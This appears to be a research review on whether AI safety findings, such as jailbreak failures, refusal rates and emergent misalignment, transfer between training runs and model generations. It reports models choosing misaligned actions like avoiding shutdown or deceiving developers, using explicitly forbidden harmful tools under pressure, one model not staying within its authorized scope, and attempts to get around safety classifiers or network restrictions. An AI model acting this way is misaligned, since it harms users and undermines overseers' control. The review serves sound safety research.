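Even sharing a seed made models only slightly more similar. Rounding differences separated the weights of same-seed runs after a single training step. By the end of training, the two same-seed reruns were 93.5% as far apart in their weights as two runs with different seeds. The correlation averaged 0.844 over three pairs of same-seed base models, compared with 0.814 for different seeds. To get a second model with the same weaknesses, a developer would have to copy the weights.

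Most pairs in the larger comparison are probably loss-matched too. Across all 25 recipes, the standard deviation of final loss between seeds was 0.0125, so two runs of the same recipe differ by about 0.014 nats on average, which is within the range of 0.01 to 0.02 found in smaller models.

These results depend on an automatic judge that makes many mistakes. It counted 53% of the answers as failures to refuse, but the estimate corrected with human labels is 28%. These errors could inflate the correlation between copies, because copies write similar answers and the judge would misclassify them in the same way. Two of the researchers therefore labeled 1,200 answers from four models by hand without knowing which model wrote them. The uncorrected gap between copies and separate runs was 0.156 under the human labels and 0.203 under the judge. The 95% interval for the human-label gap runs from 0.036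 to 0.294, so the gap is probably real, but its size is less certain than the main results suggest.

The gap also remained when Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data in supervised fine-tuning with data from other public sources. For the same three base models, it was 0.178 with the new data and 0.175 with the old, so the finding isn't specific to one set of refusal examples.

### Equal refusal that later diverges

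A developer might assume that models with the same refusal rate will keep it through further training, even if they fail on different prompts. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) tested this assumption in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They matched models on refusal, instruction following and benchmark scores after supervised fine-tuning, not on pretraining loss.

The experiment started from one checkpoint of an open 1-billion-parameter model that had seen about 49 billion tokens. Six branches each trained for another 500 million tokens, about 1% of the earlier training, on a different kind of text: ordinary web pages, filtered web pages, discussions of how AI should behave, safety text, mathematics or synthetic educational text. The safety text consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. All six branches then received the same supervised fine-tuning,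 which included refusal examples, and the same preference optimization.

After supervised fine-tuning, the branches' refusal rates on harmful requests were within about one point of one another, with the web branch at 89.5% and the safety branch at 88.2%. Preference optimization then rewarded helpful answers and did not target refusal, but it made every branch refuse less. The web branch's refusal rate fell 32.2 points to about 57%, while the safety branch's fell 24.0 points to about 64%.

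| Test of harmful requests | Refusal lost by the web branch | Refusal lost by the safety branch |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 points | 8.4 points |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 points | 27.8 points |
| XSTest (unsafe prompts) | 51.9 points | 35.7 points |
| Average | 32.2 points | 24.0 points |

The same pattern appeared when Lu and colleagues trained the branches on arithmetic with reinforcement learning instead. Both reached about 59% accuracy at finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, but refusal fell 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 in the safety branch. In a second model family, Pythia, preference optimization reduced refusal by 25.3 points in the web branch and 10.5 in the safety branch, although the two branches began nearly five points apart.

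Both the content of the text and when the model saw it mattered. The filtered web text and the mathematics gave no protection, the discussions of AI behavior gave no consistent protection, and the educational text helped on some tests. Lu and colleagues also trained two branches on the same safety text and filtered web text in opposite orders. Refusal fell by an average of 21 points when the safety text came last and 36 points when it came first.

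Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment from later checkpoints with the same 500 million tokens, and the effect shrank as those tokens became a smaller share of training.

| Tokens before the last stretch | Share of earlier training | Extra refusal kept by the safety branch |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4,001 billion | 0.0125% | 0.5 points |

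The 3.0-point figure has a standard deviation of 4.5 across seeds, so the true value could easily be zero. A fixed-size stretch of late training therefore has little effect on a model already trained on trillions of tokens. For a model trained on 4 trillion tokens, 1% would be 40 billion tokens, more than anyone tried in this experiment.

The evidence that the models matched at the start is limited. They scored about 25% on MMLU, the same as guessing, so their equal scores don't show whether they had equal knowledge. Each comparison also has only three seeds, too few to rule out small initial differences. But a head start can't explain the main result, because the safety branch didn't have one.

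The branches differed in 1% of their data, so the result doesn't rule out that equal loss predicts behavior when the data is fixed. But that condition is very demanding, because a developer would have to know the last 1% of the training text, and its order, before using equal scores to predict how well refusal will hold up.

### How the training text portrays AI

Larger changes to the data can alter what a model tends to do while its capabilities stay almost the same. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) compared four models that shared an architecture, a training method and nearly all of their data, and differed only in the text about AI systems. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens.

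One model trained on unchanged web text. For another, the researchers used a list of blocked terms to remove documents about AI, which flagged 9.3% of the main pretraining data, and replaced them with other text. The other two models trained on the unchanged text plus about 1% synthetic documents, including news articles, research papers and stories. One model's synthetic documents showed an AI choosing a harmful action in a high-stakes situation, while the other's showed it choosing a safe one.

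To measure propensities, Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 questions in which an AI must choose between a safe action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving its developers. They generated the synthetic documents from 2,671 of these, which came from articles about AI safety. The remaining 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect generalizes. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

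| Text about AI in the pretraining data | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The model whose training data included stories of well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action about a fifth as often as the model trained on unchanged data. Its rate was just as low on the textbook questions, so it hadn't merely memorized answers to particular questions. The stories of misaligned AI had a much smaller effect, and none on the textbook questions.

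After post-training, the models scored similarly on seven capability benchmarks, averaging 49% for the model with unchanged data, 48% for the one without AI text and 45% for the one with stories of well-behaved AI. Two models that differ by one point in average capability can therefore differ by 14 to 18 points in how often they choose a misaligned action as base models. Adding the stories had a larger effect on capability, lowering the average by 4 points. Scores fell from 85% to 74% on easy science questions and from 66% to 55% on everyday physical reasoning. Adding the stories only near the end of training lowered the average by 2 points.

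Tice and colleagues matched the data rather than the loss, but loss barely depends on how often a model shows a rare behavior. Suppose a choice of this kind appears once in every 100,000 tokens of web text, and the AI in the text chooses the misaligned action 45% of the time. A model that assigns that action a 9% probability then has an average loss only about 0.0000045 nats per token higher than a model that assigns it 45%.

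Still, the experiment doesn't show that ordinary loss-matched runs differ this much, because the researchers deliberately changed the data. Each condition also had only one pretraining run, so some of the smaller gaps, such as the one between 45% and 51%, could be due to chance.

Two models could also match on loss even though only one of them knows a dangerous topic. Deep Ignorance (O'Brien et al., 2025, cited in Tice et al.) found that strictly filtering pretraining data can leave a model ignorant of chosen technical topics. If a dangerous topic made up one token in 10,000 and a filtered model's loss were 2 nats higher on each of those tokens, its average loss would rise by only 0.0002 nats.

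### Equal capability and unequal choices

Frontier developers rarely publish pretraining losses, so outsiders compare models by what they can do. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi, et al., 2025) tried to hold constant the capability that a task needs, so that any difference in behavior would reflect a choice. It gave a model simulated tools and a task that could be completed with either a safe tool or a harmful one. The instructions explicitly forbade the harmful tool and described the damage it would do.

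The safe tool then always returned an error, with a message that the model hadn't caused it. Meanwhile the researchers sent messages that put growing pressure on the model, for instance by shortening its deadline or threatening to cut its resources. The model could keep trying the safe tool, stop, or use the forbidden one. The benchmark has 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the unauthorized spread of AI systems, each with six kinds of pressure.

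Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0%, where a higher score means that a model chose the harmful tool more often. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest score of the models that the researchers highlighted. The score for o4-mini was 15.8% when the harmful tool had an alarming name and 59.3% when it had a harmless-sounding name, even though the tool's function and the warnings about it were the same.

The score for o4-mini changed by 43.5 points between the two tests, although its weights, and therefore its pretraining loss and capabilities, stayed the same. A propensity like this depends on particular circumstances, so a single number for the whole model can't describe it. A result about one loss-matched model would apply to the other only if both responded alike to the tool's name as well as to the task.

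The comparison between models gives less evidence about pretraining, because the models come from different developers and differ in size, data and post-training, any of which could explain the differences in their scores. In this design the safe tool also never works, so the scores measure persistence under pressure and probably overstate how often the models would choose a harmful tool in ordinary use.

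### Harmful fine-tuning and what a model already knows

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on bad answers from one combination of topic and task, such as medical advice, then tested them on other combinations. Misbehavior spread more readily to the same task on a new topic than to a new task on the same topic.

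They also pretrained a small model on artificial data to control what it learned, keeping the architecture and the kind of alignment training the same in each test. Misbehavior spread broadly after harmful fine-tuning on a task that the model had learned well, and less after harmful fine-tuning on one it had learned poorly. For one hard task, a larger share of misaligned examples in the pretraining data also made the misbehavior spread further.

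Askin and colleagues didn't compare models with equal loss. But the earlier comparison of models trained on The Pile and on C4 showed that models with nearly equal loss can be good at different things. If the small-model result holds more widely, such models would also differ in how far the effects of harmful fine-tuning spread. The evidence for this is weak, because the trend comes from six tasks in an artificial dataset.

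### Do the differences survive at the frontier?

The models in these experiments are small, mainly because pretraining takes so much compute. They have about 1 billion parameters in Chang et al. and Lu et al., and 6.9 billion in Tice et al. One pretraining rerun in Chang et al. took about 745 GPU-hours on current hardware, and each of ten 7-billion-parameter runs they cite took about 15,000 GPU-hours on older hardware.

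If larger models converge on the same behavior, the correlation between separate runs should rise with size. It was 0.784 at 150 million parameters, 0.770 at 300 million and 0.814 at 1 billion. The correlation is highest at the largest size but doesn't rise steadily, and a sevenfold range of sizes is too narrow to predict it for models hundreds of times larger. Frontier models with matched loss may well have more failing prompts in common than these models do.

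Refusal is also a narrow measure of safety, since a model can refuse unhelpfully or answer without saying anything dangerous. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the safety branch also refused more harmless requests that sounded risky, and a separate classifier showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' answers were. The safety text mostly preserved a general readiness to refuse.

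This objection has less force against the finding about different prompts. Chang and colleagues repeated their analysis using the judge's label for harmful content instead of its label for refusal. In the recipe they studied most closely, the correlation was 0.986 between copies and 0.821 between separate runs, almost the same as before. On harmless requests, where the mistake is to refuse, failure rates correlated at 0.988 between copies and 0.851 between separate runs. On harmful requests in plain language, the correlation between separate runs was 0.890. This was higher than on disguised requests, as one would expect if separate runs differ most on unusual inputs.

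These refusal tests gave the models no tools, so they don't show whether two loss-matched models would make the same choices when acting as agents. A model that refuses to write a harmful text may still use a forbidden tool when its task is failing.

The most serious objection is that frontier developers spend far more on post-training than these researchers could, and train models against the failures their testers find. Some evidence suggests that this would help. Askin and colleagues found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on good answers from almost any combination of topic and task brought its misbehavior close to zero. Tice and colleagues also lowered the highest misalignment rates with post-training.

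Post-training didn't remove the differences. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with unchanged data still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had seen stories of well-behaved AI. Post-training also had two unexpected effects: the model that had seen stories of misaligned AI ended up better than the one with unchanged data, and the model that had seen stories of well-behaved AI got slightly worse. Ranking the four base models by misalignment would therefore have predicted the wrong order after post-training.

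Tice and colleagues think part of the reason is that their safety examples mainly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while their questions concerned deception and power-seeking. They also left out the reinforcement learning and the more targeted safety training that frontier developers use. Training directly against deception would probably narrow the gap between 34% and 9% on questions like these.

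More post-training can also widen a gap between models, as it did for Lu and colleagues' two branches. Training that rewards only helpfulness or correct arithmetic can weaken refusals, by an amount that depends on the model's history. Frontier developers can restore the refusals afterward, and their models' average refusal rates may end up close together. But in Chang and colleagues' models, the pretraining run mainly determined which prompts still worked after post-training.

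## Carrying a safety finding from one model generation to the next

In the refusal studies, models with the same data recipe, architecture and post-training still failed on different prompts. Two generations of a commercial model have much less in common. Between releases, a developer may gather newer text, filter it differently, change the network's design, use far more compute and rebuild the post-training. The evidence that loss predicts ability applies only while the training data stay fixed, so matched loss would be weak evidence that a safety finding carries over to the next generation. Losses also usually differ between generations, since lowering the loss is one of the main reasons to train a larger model.

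People still have to use findings about one model generation to predict the behavior of the next. Researchers may spend months studying a model that its developer has replaced by the time they publish, and a company that releases several models a year may not repeat every expensive test on each one. Universal scaling laws help little because they describe average loss, not particular behaviors.

### Three positions on transfer

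Some people expect safety findings to carry over, so that a weakness in one model will probably appear in the next. They think models converge because developers train on overlapping web text, use similar architectures and tune their models toward the same kind of helpful assistant. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* gives this view some support, since even models trained on different data recipes tended to fail on the same prompts.

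Others think a finding carries over only if the conditions that produced it do too. An experiment shows that a model of a certain size, trained in a certain way, did something in a certain test. If a condition that mattered is different in the next generation, the finding may no longer hold, and researchers often don't know which conditions mattered.

The strictest position is that developers must test every model afresh, because if a second run on the same data can have different weaknesses, so can a successor trained on different data. But even fresh testing relies on results carrying over from the test to the model's use in the world. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues this about tests that describe a scenario to a model and ask what it would do. Judging safety this way assumes that the answers carry over to an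 agent, meaning the same model connected to tools and able to act, and that they hold across many real situations.

In one of Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's examples, a tester tells a model that the company will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. In the real situation, nobody would ask an agent that question, and it would have to notice an email about the replacement among lunch plans, office chat and file listings. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary, and whether such answers predict an agent's behavior is still an open question.

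Testers also need earlier findings to know what to look for. They now check new models for emergent misalignment because someone found it in an older one.

### One effect in many models

Betley and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment in 2025, after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. Researchers have since looked for it in many other models, which makes it a good test of the three positions.

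Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. They measured emergent misalignment as the gap between the two copies' scores, which leaves out the damage that any fine-tuning on code might do.

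GPT-4o showed the effect again. The table gives the gap in the open models for two random seeds.

| Model | Parameters | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
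| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | Not significant | Not significant |

Only two of the 12 open models showed a significant gap with both seeds. Three more showed a significant gap with one seed but not the other, so a researcher who ran the experiment once could have reported either that the effect exists or that it doesn't.

The gap tended to grow with model size, with a correlation of 0.67 across the 13 models. Size isn't the whole explanation, since DeepSeek-V3.1, the chat version of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, shares its pretraining but had a gap about twice as large with each seed. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned generally lost more, though they caution that this may reflect sensitivity to fine-tuning of any kind.

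The effect also depended on when fine-tuning stopped. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the insecure coding task by step 8 of 40, before a significant gap appeared. In five of the seven cases where a gap developed, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned. For GPT-4o, whose intermediate checkpoints aren't available, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed about three quarters of the misalignment and barely affected how well the model learned the task. A report that "GPT-4o becomes misaligned when trained on insecure code" is therefore true only for certain training settings.

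### What changed in newer generations

The second replication covers newer models and more kinds of harmful data. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets. They measured eight behaviors separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, on 3,202 test items, leaving out those on the same subject as the fine-tuning data. For 12 of the datasets they also trained controls on the same prompts with harmless answers, and these showed almost no effect.

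They express each change as a share of the room left for the behavior to get worse:

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}.$$

Here r is how often the model shows the behavior. If a model deceives in 20% of its answers before fine-tuning and 60% afterward, Δ is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The table gives the averages over all 13 datasets.

| Model | Average shift, all behaviors | Shift in deception |
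|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between model size and the size of the shift, which was largest in a 14-billion-parameter model. This doesn't directly contradict Schreiber and Goldstein, who saw the effect reliably only in models above 200 billion parameters and tested only insecure code in their main experiment. Domingues and colleagues' insecure-code models gave misaligned answers 0% of the time on average on the eight questions that most earlier studies used. The two studies agree that insecure code rarely makes smaller models misbehave on such questions, while other harmful data often can.

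Applying the Gemma 3 results to Gemma 4 would have overestimated the average shift by almost three times. The error would have been even larger for hallucination and discrimination, which hardly changed in Gemma 4. But deception still rose by 0.425. Deceptive answers were already common before fine-tuning, at 46% to 70% depending on the model, so that shift is an increase of roughly 13 to 23 percentage points.

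Qwen3.8 looks immune, but Domingues and colleagues suspect this is due to their fine-tuning method. They used LoRA, which changed the attention weights in only 16 of the model's 64 layers. The other 48 use state-space components that their setup didn't touch. Fine-tuning all the weights might give a different result, so the apparent immunity may be specific to this combination of model and method. They also ran only one fine-tuning seed per combination, a real weakness given how much the seed mattered in Schreiber and Goldstein's results.

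Even when the overall rate carries over to the next generation, the rates of individual behaviors may not. Among the 104 fine-tuned models, the rate on the eight standard questions predicted the average shift well, with a rank correlation of 0.84. But in 68% of the pairs with identical rates, at least one of the eight behaviors differed by more than 0.20. Jailbreak failures also had similar averages but different details.

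The first position predicts that a successor will respond much as its predecessor did, and the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 results give that little support. The second position fits the results best, but it is hard to apply because nobody can list the relevant conditions in advance. For example, few people carrying a finding over to Qwen3.8 would have thought to check how many of its layers LoRA reaches.

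### How developers judge their own successors

Anthropic publishes a document called a system card with each Claude model. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, Anthropic rates the model's alignment risk as "very low". Alignment risk here means the danger that the model will act against people's interests in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

Anthropic's argument compares Opus 5 with Claude Fable 5, which it had already given the same rating. It found that Opus 5 was no more capable than Fable 5 overall and showed no new worrying tendencies, and that its ability to act covertly was no reason for less confidence. In new tests, Opus 5 also had the best results of any Claude model to date on Anthropic's automated audit of behavior. The evidence for matching the two models is therefore an upper limit on capability and new measurements of how the model tends to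 behave.

Earlier ratings also relied on comparisons. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic left its risk assessment for that model unchanged from Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, at very low but higher than for models before Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the risk as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. The categories are coarse, so a single word can change the rating. The summary of Anthropic's (2026) card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 first gave the risk as "low", and the company corrected it to "very low" to match the detailed section.

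On September 1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the risk rating from very low to low, because recent disclosures of incidents had made Anthropic less certain. When each assessment relies on a comparison with an earlier one, new doubt about an early assessment should extend to the later ones. A reader of the July card for Opus 5 can't know about this doubt without also reading the September card, which covers different models.

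OpenAI, by contrast, shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra that same month because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to a Reuters report citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI had begun rolling out the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, only weeks earlier. If it had assumed the newer version was as safe as the older one, it would have missed the problem.

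Neither company publishes its models' pretraining losses, so outsiders can't tell which of these models, if any, are loss-matched. Knowing would add little, because OpenAI's decision depended on whether the model stayed within its scope, and Anthropic's ratings depended on capability, covert behavior and incidents.

### When benchmark scores match and longer tasks don't

The Opus 5 card also describes two models that had similar scores but performed differently on a longer task. Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on automated biology tests. For example, it scored 0.59 on a set of virology questions with images, compared with 0.56 for Mythos 5.

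Anthropic also asked each model to plan a 24-hour, $10,000 campaign to design 30 proteins that bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Opus 5 ran the task twice, at different effort settings. It delivered 17 unranked designs the first time and nothing the second, because it got stuck checking its work. Anthropic concluded, partly from this evidence, that Opus 5 was weaker than Mythos 5 and had not reached the company's threshold for helping to develop novel biological weapons.

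The blogger thezvi challenges this inference in *Claude Opus 5*, arguing that the question is what a skilled user could get out of the model, and that no such user would let it sit idle for eight hours without stepping in. The sample is also tiny, with one run of Mythos 5 and two of an early version of Opus 5, whereas Anthropic took eight attempts per model on its shorter protein and RNA tasks. Three runs can show that scores on short tests don't settle how models do on long ones, but they can't measure the difference reliably.

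### Rules that let one assessment stand for another

The most explicit rule is in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models (2025). Developers who sign the code agree to assess their most capable models for systemic risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. For each risk, a developer may classify a new model as a "similarly safe or safer model" by comparing it with a reference model. The reference model must have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the code appeared, and the developer must know it well.

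The new model then has to meet three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way the harm could occur. The model's scores on relevant quick benchmarks must be at most negligibly higher than the reference model's. And there must be no known difference in architecture, capabilities, propensities, tool access or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk. A model that meets these conditions doesn't need testing by independent outside evaluators for that risk.

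The benchmark condition makes sense for capabilities, because a model that knows less virology than a safe model is unlikely to be more dangerous in that respect. It also excludes most true successors, since a new generation normally scores higher, though the code lets developers disregard small gains that don't materially raise the risk. The condition on propensities is weaker because it covers only known differences. A developer that has measured the rate of deception in only one of the two models doesn't know of a difference, so the strength of the condition depends on how well both models have been tested.

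Anthropic's policy also uses capability to decide how much testing to do. The company evaluates every new model, but it may skip the most expensive work for a model that doesn't push the capability frontier, on the grounds that the results are unlikely to change its assessment. For Opus 5, it ran only automated biology tests and left out expert red-teaming (attempts by specialists to draw out dangerous behavior) and trials measuring how much the model helps people. Anthropic also plans a broader Risk Report on all its models every three to six months, and one such report has an appendix on Claude Opus 4.6's continuity with past models, which is itself a transfer argument.

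In its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta compared its 32-billion-parameter coding model with three models from other companies that anyone could already download. Meta concluded that releasing its model would add no frontier risk beyond that of models already available.

| Who | Reference | Evidence that must match | How it treats propensities |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | A model already assessed, or on the market before the code | Risk scenarios, benchmark scores no higher, no known difference that raises the risk | No known difference |
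| Anthropic, Opus 5 | Fable 5 for alignment, Mythos 5 for biology | No new capability frontier, no new concerning tendencies | Tests each new model |
| Meta, Code World Model | Three open models | Similar or lower scores on cyber and biology tests | Preliminary test, reported separately |

None of the three requires several training runs, and none asks about pretraining loss.

### Measuring propensities alongside capabilities

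Meta's comparison of its own model with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shows why two models with similar cyber capabilities can't be assumed to be equally safe. Meta's model solved 10 of 40 hacking challenges and gpt-oss-120b solved 11. On questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, they scored 63.6% and 61.4%, a difference within the margin of error. But Meta reports that gpt-oss-120b showed undesirable propensities at a substantially lower rate, while Meta's own model was comparable to most open models.

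Meta's conclusion also covers only risk beyond what other open models already pose, so a model could pass while behaving worse than the best of them. The assessment didn't include fine-tuning by a malicious user, which Meta plans to add later. This is a serious gap for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the emergent misalignment results show that models respond very differently to harmful fine-tuning.

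To measure propensities, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give each test question a band of suitable values, from b_l to b_u. The probability that a model with propensity θ succeeds is

$$P = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big),$$

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, a sets how sharply success falls at the edges of the band, and A makes the highest probability equal to 1.

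Suppose a question offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15. In the paper's illustration, a model succeeds if its risk aversion lies between about −3 and 1. The method raises the base sharpness of 1 to about 1.65 because this band is narrow. Three models that are equally good at arithmetic could then succeed at different rates. One with a risk aversion of −1 always succeeds, one at 1 succeeds about half the time, and one at 2 succeeds about 17% of the time.

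The researchers estimate θ by finding the value that best explains a model's answers on one set of questions, then use it to predict the model's answers on other tasks. This worked across six model families, which is encouraging for transfer because it shows that a measured propensity can help predict behavior on tasks that nobody tested. But the researchers deliberately pushed the models toward one extreme or the other, and the four propensities they studied were mild ones, such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue. Nobody has shown that the same method would work for a tendency to deceive.

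### How many runs a finding needs

Suppose a lab wants to know whether a data recipe makes models easier to jailbreak, so that it can apply the answer to a later model. The variance shares from *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (49% for the recipe, 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the post-training seed) show how many models it would need. If the lab trains n models on the recipe and post-trains each with m seeds, averaging the results leaves

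$$\frac{32}{n} + \frac{19}{n\,m}$$

percent of the variance that has nothing to do with the recipe.

| Models tested | Variance left from runs and seeds |
|---|---|
| 1 run, 1 post-training seed | 51% |
| 1 run, 6 post-training seeds | 35% |
| 3 runs, 1 post-training seed each | 17% |
| 3 runs, 2 post-training seeds each | 14% |
| 10 runs, 1 post-training seed each | 5% |

With a single checkpoint, chance contributes slightly more to the result than the recipe does. Extra post-training seeds take little compute but help little on their own, because every copy inherits the same pretraining run. New pretraining runs help much more, though they require far more compute.

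Testing one model estimates its recipe's average failure rate with a standard error of 3.44 percentage points. Testing three models from separate runs lowers the standard error to 1.99, and three runs with two seeds each would lower it to about 1.8. If a lab tests one model from each of two recipes, the standard error of the difference is about 4.9 points, so a gap of up to 9 or 10 points could easily be chance. The recipes' true averages typically differ by less than that.

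Averaging helps less when the aim is to predict a particular successor. Even a lab that knew the recipe's average exactly would typically mispredict the next model by about 3.4 points. A lab that had tested six models would typically be off by about 3.9 points, compared with 4.9 after testing only one.

These numbers are rough. If the recipe's true share were 12%, the bottom of its 95% interval, three runs with two seeds each would still leave about 23% to 25% of the variance to chance, about twice as much as the recipe explains. The shares also cover only the recipe and the seeds. No comparable figures exist for how much variance a new size, architecture or post-training method adds.

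Detailed safety findings carry over to a new model less well than averages do. In a comparison of 91 jailbreak templates, the most effective template on a model was still the most effective after a new post-training seed in 67% of model pairs, but after a new pretraining run on the same data in only 27%. A developer that patches the most effective jailbreak found on the old model may therefore miss the most effective one on the new model.

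Frontier developers do a single pretraining run per model, so they can measure variation from post-training but not from pretraining. They could train several small models on the new recipe, but the results might not transfer to large ones.

### What a claim of transfer should state

The claim that a new model is as safe as the old one is almost impossible to disprove. A useful claim names a measurable property, such as the average failure rate on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, and goes no further than the evidence. That average does not show how the model will respond to particular prompts or what it will do as an agent with tools.

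A claim that a safety finding carries over to a new model should state what was the same in both models and what differed. For emergent misalignment, the list would include the fine-tuning data, the learning rate, the number of steps, the fine-tuning method and which layers it changed. For the comparison between Opus 5 and Fable 5, it would include overall capability, the ability to act covertly and the results of the behavior audit. Matching pretraining losses would also belong on the list, but only as weak evidence.

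It should also give the number of independent pretraining runs, post-training seeds and fine-tuning seeds behind the result. Reporting one run and one seed is acceptable if the claim is modest. For an effect like the one in Llama-3.1-70B, which was significant with one seed but not the other, a single run doesn't support a claim in either direction.

Finally, whoever makes the claim should state what observation would show it to be wrong. If the lab has tested three runs with two seeds each, it could predict the next model's average failure rate and give up the claim that nothing has changed if the rate lands more than about 8 points away, twice the typical error. For Opus 5, evidence that the model had evaded oversight would count heavily against the "very low" rating. Anthropic's monitoring of the model's internal use found none, although it found attempts to get around safety classifiers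 or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The lab should choose the cutoff before the test, as was done for the predictions in the jailbreak study, so that a surprising result can't be explained away afterward.
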